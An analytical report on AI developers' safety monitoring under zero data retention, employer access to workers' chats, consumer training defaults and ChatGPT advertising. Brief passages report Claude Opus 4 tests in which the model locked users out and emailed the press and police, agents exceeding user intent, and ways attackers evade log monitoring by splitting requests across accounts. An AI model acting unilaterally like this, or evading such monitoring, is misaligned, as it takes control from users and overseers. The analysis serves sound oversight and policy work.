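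Two techniques reduce how much a customer has to rely on trust. Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of a computer chip, where even the machine's operator cannot see the data. With remote attestation, the chip produces a signed record of exactly which program is running, so a customer can check that it is the one an expert inspected. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses both in *Improving Safety with Privacy* and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because a developer that learns of a new attack wants to change its detector the same day, and the earlier inspection doesn't cover the changed program.

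OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its developer documentation now refers readers to an appendix of such a paper. Anthropic published a white paper on its June rule. But by early September neither company had published an independent audit of its design, or the criteria its software uses to identify cyberattacks.

### Comparing the options

A developer that gets the bank's request has four main choices.

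| | Developer keeps logs | Per-request checks only | Customer stores logs | Developer stores logs under customer-managed keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Anthropic's June rule | Ordinary ZDR | EFS; OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The other version in OpenAI's August preview |
| Who holds the text | Developer, or the cloud partner on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | Nobody, once the model has answered | Customer | Developer |
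| Who holds the keys | Developer, unless the customer adds its own | No stored text to lock | Customer | Customer |
| Who sees alerts | Developer, whose reviewers can read flagged text | Developer, one request at a time | Customer; OpenAI also sees category and severity | Customer; OpenAI also sees category and severity |
| Who can act | Developer | Developer, on what one request reveals | Customer; OpenAI can also act on its signal | Customer; OpenAI can also act on its signal |
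| Who pays | Developer, for storage and review | Nobody for storage; victims pay for missed attacks | Customer, for storage and review | Developer for storage, customer for review |

Anthropic does not charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but the customer's cloud provider bills it for storing, reading and moving the data. Staff time may cost more. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. Gogia likewise says that zero data retention moves investigative work to the customer rather than eliminating it.

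The bank already has a security team that watches for stolen passwords and dishonest employees, so it can take on this work. That team also has context that Anthropic's reviewers lack, such as which engineer is authorized to attack the login page this week. A law firm with thirty staff may have nobody to read an alert on a Saturday night. Keeping logs with the developer could be safer for that firm, if its duties to clients allow it.

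Storing the text also creates a risk that true ZDR avoids, because thieves can steal a stored record and courts can demand it. Anthropic says that EFS gives customers the same privacy as ZDR, but this is true only of what Anthropic keeps. In the *New York Times*' copyright suit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said that ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never had their data. Under EFS, the bank would have a searchable record of everything its software asked Claude, and an opponent in a lawsuit could ask the bank for it.

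How long customers keep the data therefore matters, but accounts differ. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that they must still keep it for 30 days. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that they store it under their own retention policies. Anthropic's announcement mentions only a "rolling window" of traffic. The bank should get the retention period in writing before it signs.

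### When the customer is the attacker

Alerting the customer works best against an outside thief. If someone steals one of the bank's API keys, the bank and the developer both want to stop the attack, and the bank can cancel the key within minutes.

A dishonest employee is harder to deal with. The alert goes to the security team, which works only if the employee is not on that team. An administrator who controls the storage might delete the logs or the alerts. The bank can reduce this danger by giving control of the storage to people who do not use the model, and by using storage that nobody can alter for a fixed period. The bank makes those decisions, and Anthropic can do little if the bank makes them badly.

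The arrangement is weakest when the customer is the attacker. Suppose a criminal group registers a software company, passes the eligibility checks and uses Claude to break into hospitals. The monitoring detects the pattern and sends the alert to the criminals, who learn which methods to change.

OpenAI's design has an advantage here because OpenAI also receives the signal. Category and severity reveal little, but several signals of "cyberattack, severe" in a week are enough to justify suspending an account or asking its owner for an explanation. The disadvantage is that OpenAI may suspend an innocent customer on evidence its staff have never read. The bank would then have to choose between temporarily losing the service and showing OpenAI the text it had wanted to keep private.

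Anthropic did not say in its September announcement whether its own enforcement staff also receive some signal. It has other defences. It decides who is eligible, continues to check individual requests, and can withdraw the terms of the interim ZDR arrangement in response to misuse. But Anthropic considers checks on single requests insufficient for its strongest models, so much depends on how carefully it chooses the customers. Large banks are unlikely to be fronts for criminals, though the danger will grow if Anthropic meets its aim of making EFS broadly available.

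An attacker can also spread the work over several victims. Suppose the twenty suspicious requests came from ten stolen accounts at ten different companies, two from each. Within each company, the odds of an attack would be only about 1 to 25,000. Someone who could see all ten accounts and tell that the requests were connected would put the odds at 10 to 1. A developer that holds all the logs can at least look for such connections. If each customer holds its own logs, the monitoring software would have to pass some information between customers, and neither company said in its announcement whether it does.

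The same gap applies when a model misbehaves without being told to. EFS monitors for agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into an internal database. If Claude did this once at each of forty companies, each company's security team might treat it as an isolated fault. Anthropic could see the pattern and retrain the model only if the customers reported the incidents. Pogorelec reports that the stored text is not available for training models or even classifiers. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means Anthropic learns less from its own models' failures.

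A contract could fill part of the gap without exposing much text. The bank might agree to report the number and type of confirmed incidents each month, and to preserve relevant logs for an outside investigator if the developer has strong evidence of an attack.

### Customers outside the schemes

Anthropic's data retention requirement remains the default, although in September CX Today reported that Anthropic had dropped it and The Business Index's *Anthropic Reverses Data Policy As Customers Push Back Before IPO* (2026) described it as scrapped. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets a minimum of 30 days for every model on its list, and Anthropic added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to that list on 9 November.

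A business customer can avoid the rule in two ways. It can join EFS, though according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, submitting the application form does not guarantee access. Or, if eligible, it can use the interim ZDR arrangement, which covers Fable models but not Mythos, and only in the customer's own internal applications. The bank could use it for a tool that helps staff summarise loan files, but apparently not for a chatbot that serves its clients. Anthropic describes the arrangement as temporary and can change or withdraw it.

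Customers who use Claude through Microsoft Foundry were still waiting for EFS in late November. Anthropic had also promised it for Claude Enterprise, but Pogorelec does not list that product among the places where the beta runs. So the bank's staff chats, which made up most of its original request, would still be in Anthropic's ordinary logs.

OpenAI's scheme covers eligible API and enterprise customers, but The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that it does not extend to consumer versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI presented its August preview as a way to continue offering ZDR, but its documentation describes two ways it can use its right to withhold ZDR from a particular customer.

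Under what OpenAI calls Private Retention, the company keeps text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no person reads it unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read text that classifiers have flagged. A customer that left Anthropic over the 30-day rule could in principle receive a notice from OpenAI that allows something similar. Anthropic applied its rule to everyone by default, while OpenAI has reserved the power to do so case by case.

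### A retreat or a better design

The Business Index linked Anthropic's change to its coming share sale. The timing fits, since Anthropic filed its prospectus the following month, but a company losing customers would have had reason to act anyway. Mowshowitz later listed the rule among several possible causes of Anthropic's slow third quarter. Anthropic presented the new terms as a response to feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Nobody disputes, then, that customers caused the change, but whether safety suffered remains an open question.

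The interim arrangement is the best evidence that it did. Anthropic had argued that checking single requests was not enough for models this capable. Yet for almost twelve weeks, until the beta opened, it let eligible customers use those models with only those checks. One of its stated reasons for storing data was stolen credentials at business customers, the same group that received the exemption. Anthropic could have kept the June rule until EFS was ready. It judged, in effect, that keeping those customers was worth the added risk, and it has not published an estimate of that risk.

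EFS itself is easier to defend, because a strict rule doesn't protect anyone who refuses to accept it. In an invented example, 100 companies insist on zero data retention. Under the June rule, 40 switch retention on. The other 60 stay on older models or go to a rival, where automated systems check their requests one at a time. Under EFS, 90 companies accept monitoring. If the June rule caught every attack at the 40 companies it covered, EFS would still catch more attacks in total if it detected at least 45% of the attacks at its 90 companies.

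This comparison makes EFS look slightly better than it is. A company that stays on an older model is using a less capable one, so an attacker who steals its key can do less damage. The 45% figure is also an average over all kinds of attack. It is probably higher for stolen keys, because the victim gets the alert and wants to act, and could be close to zero when the customer is the attacker.

Anthropic's change was therefore first a retreat and then an improvement. From September to November it gave up monitoring that it had called necessary, to satisfy customers. The design that followed is better than the June rule for a bank with its own security team, but worse at catching dishonest customers unless Anthropic also gets a signal like OpenAI's. The two companies could measure how much worse by letting outside testers run simulated attacks through willing customers' accounts, and publish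 the share of attacks that each arrangement detects.

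## Answering employers who want to see workers' conversations

The bank also asked the developer to let its managers read any employee's chats. The developer could lose the contract by refusing but would lose very little by agreeing, because the employees who would object don't pay for the service and can't take the bank's business to a rival.

In July 2024, OpenAI launched an interface that let the owners of a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace retrieve time-stamped conversations. OpenAI said it would help customers in finance, healthcare, law and government meet logging and audit requirements. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google now offer something similar, so a developer that refused employers all access would be the exception. Developers still have to decide how much an employer sees, who at the employer sees it and what employees know about it.

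### What an employer can retrieve

In ChatGPT Enterprise, an ordinary administrator cannot open staff conversations. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, only the workspace owner has that permission and can grant it to others. The API keeps its logs for 30 days, so an employer that wants a longer record has to keep downloading them. An employee can lock a chat with a PIN, but the lock works only inside ChatGPT, so the employer still receives the messages.

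Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* describes an activity feed in Claude Enterprise that lists who did what and when, such as creating a chat or uploading a file. Anthropic keeps the feed for six years, and it contains no prompts or responses. To read conversations, the employer needs a more powerful key, which the organisation's owner creates. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API*, this key gives access to data including chats, files, and transcripts from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and from Anthropic's browser extension.

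Microsoft stores prompts to Microsoft 365 Copilot in the employee's mailbox, where the employer's lawyers can search them much as they search email. Microsoft warns that prompts will turn up in any broad mailbox search unless someone filters them out. A lawyer looking for emails about a late payment might come across an employee's question to Copilot about depression.

Google puts Gemini conversations in Vault, its tool for legal discovery (finding and handing over records for a lawsuit). Google first let administrators search and export them by user and date (Google, 2025). Employers can also use these exports for everyday monitoring. AGAT Software sells an add-on that uses them to let administrators "view users' prompts comfortably" on AGAT's site.

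| Product | Where the employer finds the text | Who controls access | Temporary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Compliance Platform | Workspace owner | Available to the employer for 30 days |
| Claude Enterprise | Compliance API or a full export | Organisation's owners | Kept for at least 30 days and available to the employer |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Employee's mailbox and audit tools | Administrators who assign search and viewing roles | Gone for the user, but a copy remains for the employer |
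| Gemini in Workspace | Google Vault | Administrators who assign Vault privileges | Not logged without Vault; kept under the employer's rules with it |

The products differ most when an employee deletes an ordinary chat. In Claude, the text is deleted, and the employer can see only that a chat existed unless it exported a copy beforehand. In Gemini, the employer can override the deletion with a legal hold, which keeps the conversation visible to Vault administrators after it disappears from the employee's view (Google, 2026). Google's approach suits a bank that must preserve evidence. Anthropic's gives the employee more control, but a bank that must keep records has to copy chats before anyone can delete them.

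### "Temporary" chats and what employees are told

In most of these products, labeling a chat "temporary" means only that it stays out of the employee's own history and the model's memory, though an employee may reasonably think it means that nobody else will see the chat. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* tells Team and Enterprise users that account owners can export these conversations. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot’s Temporary Chat* (2025) demonstrates that the full text of a temporary Copilot prompt can also be retrieved, along with the time the user sent it.

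Google handles this best. According to Google's *Control temporary chats and chat deletion in the Gemini App*, temporary chats are off by default if the employer uses Vault for Gemini. If the employer turns them on, a message in the app warns that administrators might still see the activity. Employees get this warning when they need it, rather than in a notice they saw when the account opened and may have forgotten.

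OpenAI does give such a notice at set-up, and its *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* repeats that administrators may access, export, keep and delete an employee's chats, and may choose to share them with OpenAI for training. It advises people to use a personal account for anything unrelated to work. They should open that account with a personal email address, because an employer that claims its web domain may later take control of accounts that use a work address.

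OpenAI's public wording has been less consistent. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, compared versions of OpenAI's enterprise privacy page from 22 and 28 May 2026. The old version read "only end users can view their conversations" within an organisation. In the new one, administrators can view, export and delete them. The comparison does not show which ChatGPT plan the old sentence described. If it was Enterprise, the sentence had been wrong since OpenAI launched the compliance interface almost two years earlier. If it was the smaller Business plan, employees lost a written assurance. Either way, an employee who had relied on the old page would have had to reread the page to learn that administrators could view their conversations.

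### The employer's case and the worker's

The bank has good reasons to want some access. Staff may paste clients' account details into prompts, or a dishonest trader may use the model to plan a fraud. The bank may also have a legal duty to keep records. In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission rules require broker-dealers to keep business communications for at least three years. EU rules require investment firms to record communications about client orders and keep them for five years. It is less clear whether these rules cover a question that an adviser asks a model and shows to nobody else, so the bank's lawyers have to decide for each role.

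Employees often treat a prompt more like a rough note than a letter. People ask models to explain things they think they should already know. If they expect a supervisor to read the question, some will stop asking, and the bank will get less from a product it pays for. Others will move to personal accounts on their phones, where the bank cannot protect its clients' data.

Under the EU's GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis for monitoring staff, must tell them about it and may collect only what its purpose requires. Consent is seldom a valid basis, because employees cannot freely refuse their employer. Employers more often rely on their "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the employee's rights. In Germany, works councils, which employees elect, also have a say over technology that can monitor behaviour or performance.

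The leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. A Romanian company had banned personal use of its computers. It recorded an engineer's messages on a work account, including private ones to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him. The court found, by 11 votes to 6, that Romania had failed to protect his private life. Among other things, the Romanian courts had not checked whether the company had told him beforehand how far the monitoring would go, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. A bank therefore can't rely on a rule that the AI model is for work only.

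The Bărbulescu judgment also matters in the United Kingdom, which is party to the same human-rights convention and has kept most of the GDPR. In 2024, the UK's data protection regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 workers. The regulator found that the company could have used a less intrusive method, such as identity cards. The same objection applies to a bank that reads every chat when group totals would answer its question.

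The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that monitor and evaluate workers, including a duty to inform the workers first. These were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months. The duties would probably cover software that scores employees from their prompts, but not an ordinary archive of chats.

American law leaves employers much freer. Federal privacy law generally allows an employer to read messages if it provides the system or the employee has consented, and it can obtain that consent in a handbook. Some states require notice. New York employers must tell new staff in writing about electronic monitoring and get them to acknowledge it, or face a $500 penalty for a first violation. Federal labour law protects most private-sector employees who discuss pay or organise, whether or not they have a union. A manager who searched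 prompts for the word "union" could break that law even if every employee had signed the notice.

A developer that sells in all these places could design its product for the most permissive country and leave each customer to comply with its own law. This would save the developer effort, but an employer could then break the law by accepting the default settings.

### Microsoft's Productivity Score

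In November 2020, Microsoft released Productivity Score, a dashboard that showed how an organisation used its office software. Administrators could see figures for named employees, such as how many days out of the past 28 each had sent email or used chat. Microsoft said it had not designed the product to monitor individuals. Administrators could hide the names, but the names were visible by default.

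Wolfie Christl, a privacy researcher in Vienna, publicly criticised the feature, and newspapers covered the story. On 1 December, about a week later, Microsoft said it would remove the names and report those measures only for the organisation as a whole. It later renamed the product Adoption Score.

Microsoft could give in to public criticism with little risk to its sales, because customers bought its office software for other reasons and few would have left over a dashboard. Such criticism would have less effect on a feature that a regulated bank needs before it can sign a contract. But Microsoft's quick change suggests that workers' names had added little to the product's stated purpose of showing whether organisations used the software they paid for.

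Employers can again see workers' names in some AI products' usage data. ChatGPT's task insights show only the kinds of work people do, and a chart of these insights omits groups with fewer than ten members. But OpenAI's *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* also describes an export that lists each person's name, email address, number of messages and rank within the workspace. The export contains no message text, but a manager could use it to reward people for sending many messages. Microsoft is more careful with its Copilot Dashboard, which by default shows group figures only for groups of at least ten people, though administrators can lower that minimum to five.

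### From "show me what each employee asks" to a narrower feature

Suppose the bank's head of operations asks the developer for a page showing each employee's questions. The developer should first find out why. In this case, the bank wants to know whether the licences are worth the money, stop staff from pasting in client data, and be able to answer its regulator.

The bank's lawyers decide that it has a legal duty to keep records for 600 advisers and traders. The bank therefore needs a searchable archive of their work chats for the compliance department. It has no such duty for the other 19,400 employees, so it can set a shorter retention period for their chats.

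To judge the licences, the bank needs to know which departments use the model and for what kinds of task. Group figures can show this, but a minimum group size protects individuals less than it seems to. Suppose a team of ten averages 12 prompts per person a week, and the average rises to 15 when an eleventh person joins. If the others' usage hasn't changed, the newcomer wrote 11 × 15 − 10 × 12 = 45 prompts. The bank can prevent this by reporting quarterly and leaving out teams whose membership has just changed.

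Unlike group figures, an automatic check can stop a leak of client data, and no manager has to read anything. Microsoft's tools can restrict prompts that contain sensitive information, such as card numbers. With Claude's "inference hooks", the employer's own security server receives each prompt before the model does and can block it. Because that server receives every prompt, the bank should set it to discard the ones it lets through.

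The bank might still want alerts about individuals. Suppose 20 of its 20,000 employees are stealing data, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It flags 18 thieves and about 200 innocent people, so more than nine in ten alerts are false. An alert should therefore start a limited check by the security team, and the employee's manager should hear about it only if that check finds something. Microsoft's tools for this work replace names with pseudonyms, so a reviewer can judge the text before learning who wrote it.

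In Europe, the bank must tell everyone it monitors, and in Germany the works council has to agree to the monitoring first. The bank's simplest course is to give all its staff the same notice, including those in American states that don't require one. A notice also makes the security checks more effective, because people are less likely to paste in client data if they know the bank checks for it.

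**Who can search, and does anyone record the search?** Google Vault logs what each Vault user did and when, according to Google's *Vault log events*. An employer can also require a second person to approve every export, according to Google's *Get started with Vault search & export*. But opening a case for one employee does not limit an investigator to that employee's data, because all the data the investigator may access is searchable from any case, according to Google's *Use Vault to search Gemini app*.

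Anthropic also records every use of its compliance interface, and the customer can read those records. But according to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*, the records trace each use to a key, which several people may share. The bank should give each investigator a separate key or require them to use software that records their names. Someone outside the security team should review the records, because they will not deter improper searches if only the investigators read them.

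The app could show users the privacy setting in a line above the chat box. An adviser might see "The bank keeps these chats for five years", and a cashier might see "Managers cannot see these chats; investigators can, with approval". The developer has to build this, because the bank cannot add it to the developer's app. It would cost little, and it would give every employee facts that most now have to look for in a help page.

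| What the bank wanted | What the first request would have given it | Narrower feature |
|---|---|---|
| To judge whether licences are worth the money | Every prompt, by name | Quarterly task types for groups of at least ten |
| To protect client data | Managers reading chats after the leak | A check that blocks the prompt and tells the employee why |
| To answer the regulator | Chats of all 20,000 employees | An archive for the 600 in regulated roles |
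| To investigate misconduct | Open access for any manager | A search of one person's chats, with a reason, a second approver and a log |

The narrower version takes more work to build than a single page of chats, but it gives the bank everything it said it needed. Offering it is therefore much less likely to lose the developer the contract than refusing. If the bank still insists that any manager should be able to browse the chats, the developer learns that the bank wants something it did not mention. The safety logs that the bank may hold under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards need the same limits.

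### What a business customer may tell the model to do

An employer could also instruct the model itself to steer workers away from questions about pay, assure them that their chats are private, or report anyone who sounds disloyal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for their models limit such instructions.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of the developer (here, the business that builds on the model), and the developer's instructions above the user's. By default, the model should not mislead the user by stating something false or withholding something important. Otherwise OpenAI gives businesses broad latitude, reasoning that those that restrict users too much will do worse in an open market. That reasoning is weak in the workplace, because a bank cashier has to use whatever chatbot the bank has bought, while a shopper who finds a store's chatbot irritating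 can leave.

Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, a business customer may restrict Claude's topics, give it a persona or change its defaults, but may not turn Claude against the basic interests of the people it talks to. Whatever the customer instructs, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere. It should not deceive them in ways that damage their interests, and it should refuse to take part in clearly illegal acts against them, including unauthorised data collection.

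Under these rules, the bank could tell Claude not to discuss the monitoring policy, and Claude should then tell an employee who asks that it can't help with that question. The bank could not have Claude promise employees privacy they don't have. An instruction to report suspected leaks to the security team is harder to judge, because it may be lawful only if the bank has told its staff, and Claude usually can't find out whether it has.

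Models can also report people without being told to. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described tests in which it gave the model access to a computer, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users and a prompt urging it to take initiative. The model often locked users out of systems or emailed the press and the police. The situations were artificial, but an employer that connects a model to email and tells it to "act boldly" recreates part of the set-up.

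These rules apply only to the model. When an administrator downloads a year of chats through a compliance interface, the model is not involved, so it cannot refuse.

### Do models follow the rules?

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow their developers' published rules as a whole. It split the rules into more than 100 statements and generated prompts to test each one. Each developer's own models then judged the answers by that developer's rules. Even by this minimal standard, it found compliance gaps of up to 20% across 16 models from six developers.

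Newer Claude models follow Anthropic's constitution better in tests. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *How well do models follow their constitutions?*, drew 205 testable rules from the constitution. An automated tester then held long conversations with each model and tried to make it break the rules. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, broke them in about 15% of cases, and Sonnet 4.6, from 2026, in about 2%. Better training in general may explain much of the improvement, so the results are weak evidence that the constitution caused it.

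Neither result separately measures how well models follow the rules that protect users from a business customer. A model could score 98% overall and still fail often when an employer tells it to lie about monitoring. The bank's staff representatives could test this by instructing the model to tell employees that nobody can read their chats, then asking it about privacy in 300 different ways. If it never gave the false assurance, they could be 95% confident that its failure rate on such questions was below about 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With a 1% failure rate, the model would still mislead about 200 of the 20,000 employees if each asked once.

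## Setting rules for consumer data and advertising under growth targets

OpenAI advises people to use a personal account for anything unrelated to work. A bank cashier who does this keeps those chats away from the bank's administrators but loses the protection of the bank's lawyers. The cashier instead accepts terms written by the developer and, on a free plan, can't put pressure on the developer by withholding a fee. The developer can train on the chats or show advertisements beside them to meet its growth targets.

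The developer has to decide whether to train on such chats, how long to keep them, which setting applies to people who don't choose one, and whether to sell advertising.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until August 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only with their permission. heise online's *Opt-out required* notes that this had set the company apart from its competitors. The looser terms that followed applied to Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code sessions from those accounts. Businesses, governments, schools and API customers kept the stricter rule.

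If the training setting is on, Anthropic may train on a consumer's new chats and on any old ones the consumer resumes. It keeps that data for five years. For people who decline, it keeps chats for 30 days after they are deleted. Deleting a conversation keeps it out of future training. Wheeler found that even when people decline, Anthropic may still process chats that its systems flag for safety review or that users report as feedback. The new policy also added device location to the data Anthropic collects automatically.

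Anthropic told users that they were "always in control of this setting". The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes the pop-up that presented the setting to existing users. A large black "Accept" button dominated it. The training switch was small, already on, and next to text that began "You can help". A faint "Not now" button let people postpone the decision. The Decoder gave the deadline for choosing as 28 September, while Anthropic's announcement now gives 8 October.

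Anthropic's wording was accurate, since anyone could switch training off. But a person in a hurry could press the most visible button and agree to training without noticing the question. If Anthropic had wanted to know what its users preferred, it would have offered two buttons of equal size.

According to Wheeler, Anthropic invoked its "legitimate interest", which does not require consent under Europe's GDPR. The Decoder argues that the design violates the GDPR because a pre-ticked box is not valid consent, but that conclusion is too firm because it assumes Anthropic relied on consent.

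Anthropic's safety reason for wanting the data was that chats would improve its detection of harmful content. This reason is narrower than it looks, because Anthropic could already process flagged chats from people who declined and so did not need the new setting to study most of the misuse it detected. It did lack a large supply of harmless conversations, which can teach a detector to stop flagging innocent people, but a sample of volunteers might have provided much of that benefit.

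### Why the default decides most outcomes

Suppose a share *f* of users actively chooses whether to allow training, and a share *p* of those users agrees. Everyone else leaves the setting unchanged.

- Share taking part if the setting starts on = 1 − *f*(1 − *p*)
- Share taking part if the setting starts off = *fp*

The difference between the two is 1 − *f*, which is exactly the share of people who never chose. With invented figures of *f* = 30% and *p* = 40%, the results are:

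| Design | Who takes part | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Setting starts on | Everyone except those who refuse | 82% |
| Setting starts off | Only those who agree | 12% |
| No starting position, and everyone must choose | Those who agree, if the others would choose in the same proportions | 40% |

A developer can therefore report that 82% of its users "allow" training when only 40% would have said yes to a plain question.

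Measured effects can be nearly this large. *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (Johnson, Bellman and Lohse, 2002) describes an online health survey that ended with a tick box about receiving more surveys. 48% of people took part when they had to tick the box to opt in, and 96% did when they had to tick it to opt out. By the formula, about half of them made no active choice. The true share may be lower, because some people treat a default as advice and follow it deliberately.

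Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020) found in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* that only 0.23% of American ad impressions came from people who had used the industry's scheme to opt out of behavioural targeting. In 2021, Apple reversed the default by requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. In the first weeks, the analytics company Flurry found that only about one in eight users worldwide allowed it. The two groups differ in many ways, but their underlying wishes are very unlikely to have differed by nearly that much.

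Johnson, Shriver and Du also found that ads shown to people who had opted out earned 52% less. This gives a company that depends on advertising revenue a strong reason to make the opt-out hard to find.

These figures don't measure how many Claude users switched training off, and Anthropic's announcement gave no estimate. The rate was probably well above 0.23%, because Anthropic showed the choice to every existing user instead of leaving it in a menu. The company could measure the effect of its design by showing a random sample of new users a screen with two equal buttons. If 45% agreed to training on that screen and 85% on the usual one, the usual layout would account for 40 percentage points of the apparent agreement.

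### The case for training on consumers' chats

Developers can learn from ordinary conversations where their models fail ordinary users, which they can't learn from a set of exam questions. There is also a respectable argument for allowing training on chats by default. One person's chats improve a model by almost nothing, and people who decline still benefit from other people's data. Even someone who wants everybody to take part therefore gains nothing by opting in themselves. If the developer waits for volunteers, it may end up with a small group of enthusiasts whose questions are unlike everyone else's.

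The risk varies much more from person to person than the benefit does. A long conversation about a divorce could do its author great harm if it leaked, while a request for a soup recipe would do none, yet the person discussing the divorce is no more likely to have noticed the switch. Models can also reproduce parts of their training data. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has warned of growing evidence of such extraction. Anthropic uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, but did not say in its announcement how much they miss.

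A developer that turns the setting on by default could reduce the risk by excluding chats about health, money or relationships unless the user chooses to include them. It could also offer users who opt in something in return, such as a higher usage limit. Both measures are more expensive for the developer than only turning the setting on by default.

Consumers who dislike these terms have few alternatives. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, using questions based mainly on California's privacy law. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some kept chats indefinitely. The wording on training is tentative because the study examined the companies' documents, not their systems,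 and the documents often left out essential information.

Because all six companies use the same default, none of them loses many customers over it. Before August 2025, a person who cared about training on consumer data could choose Claude for that reason.

### How advertising came to ChatGPT

In 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising a "last resort" for the company's business model, but in January 2026 he confirmed that it was coming. According to the trade publication Storyboard18, he cited the immense cost of running AI systems and the need to serve people who prefer not to pay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) adds that OpenAI wanted more sources of revenue before a possible share sale. OpenAI did not break a commitment, because Altman's earlier remark had not ruled ads out, but the change shows that a statement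 of reluctance gives users little assurance.

OpenAI set out its rules before the first ad ran, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It said that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would never sell them users' data. Users could turn off personalisation, and OpenAI would always offer some way to avoid ads. The company also said it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that it put users' trust ahead of revenue.

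The test began in the United States on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. Labelled ads appeared below the answers. More expensive plans still had no ads, and people on the free plan could opt out of ads if they accepted fewer messages a day.

Some of these rules are firmer than others. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said that independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users would "always remain true". For the period of the test only, it also said it would not show ads to people it knew or predicted to be under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health and politics. It said it would expand "as safeguards mature". The rule about children has the weaker wording, although a parent might well consider it the most important.

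### What advertisers and OpenAI learn

OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the current conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier reactions to ads. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), software turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations to look up possible ads, and a specially trained language model also picks candidates based on the chat. In February, OpenAI said it would put the most relevant ad first. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that by October the system was running auctions, in which an advertiser's bid normally counts as well as relevance.

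OpenAI's ad system runs separately from the one that writes ChatGPT's replies, which is good evidence for the company's promise of independent answers. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* covers reports from before the launch that OpenAI's models might prioritize sponsored content, along with a denial by Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products. Because the systems are separate, the model writing the answer doesn't need information about who is paying. However, OpenAI could still later train that model towards conversations that attract more valuable ads.

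Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but they can still learn something about individuals. Suppose a lender pays to appear in conversations about debt. The lender never sees a user's chat, but if the user clicks the ad, the lender knows that this visitor was probably asking about debt. Targeting a narrower subject would tell the lender more. OpenAI has promised safeguards against narrow targeting, and they matter about as much as the promise to keep chats private.

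Under its European privacy policy of August 2026, OpenAI may also receive data from advertisers, including details of people's purchases, and use it to choose and measure ads. Europeans on the free and Go plans can consent to personalised ads or get generic ones. A free option without ads has tighter usage limits. Generic ads are based on the current chat, location, time of day and type of device, but not on past chats.

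Keeping ads away from sensitive topics does not fully protect users from sensitive inferences. A user who asks about ginger tea, looser work clothes and parental leave has not mentioned a pregnancy. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the regulator's study of advertising in AI systems, warns that software may combine such signals to infer things a person never stated and would not expect it to deduce. The study concludes that existing data protection law covers this, so companies must know which inferences influence their ads, and people must be able to understand how their prompts affect what they see.

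### The pressure to loosen the advertising rules

On 31 August, OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ad revenue had reached an annualized rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers grew from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. In early December, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the annualized rate had been $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales. The higher figure may reflect a seasonal peak, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, so ads are still a small part of its business.

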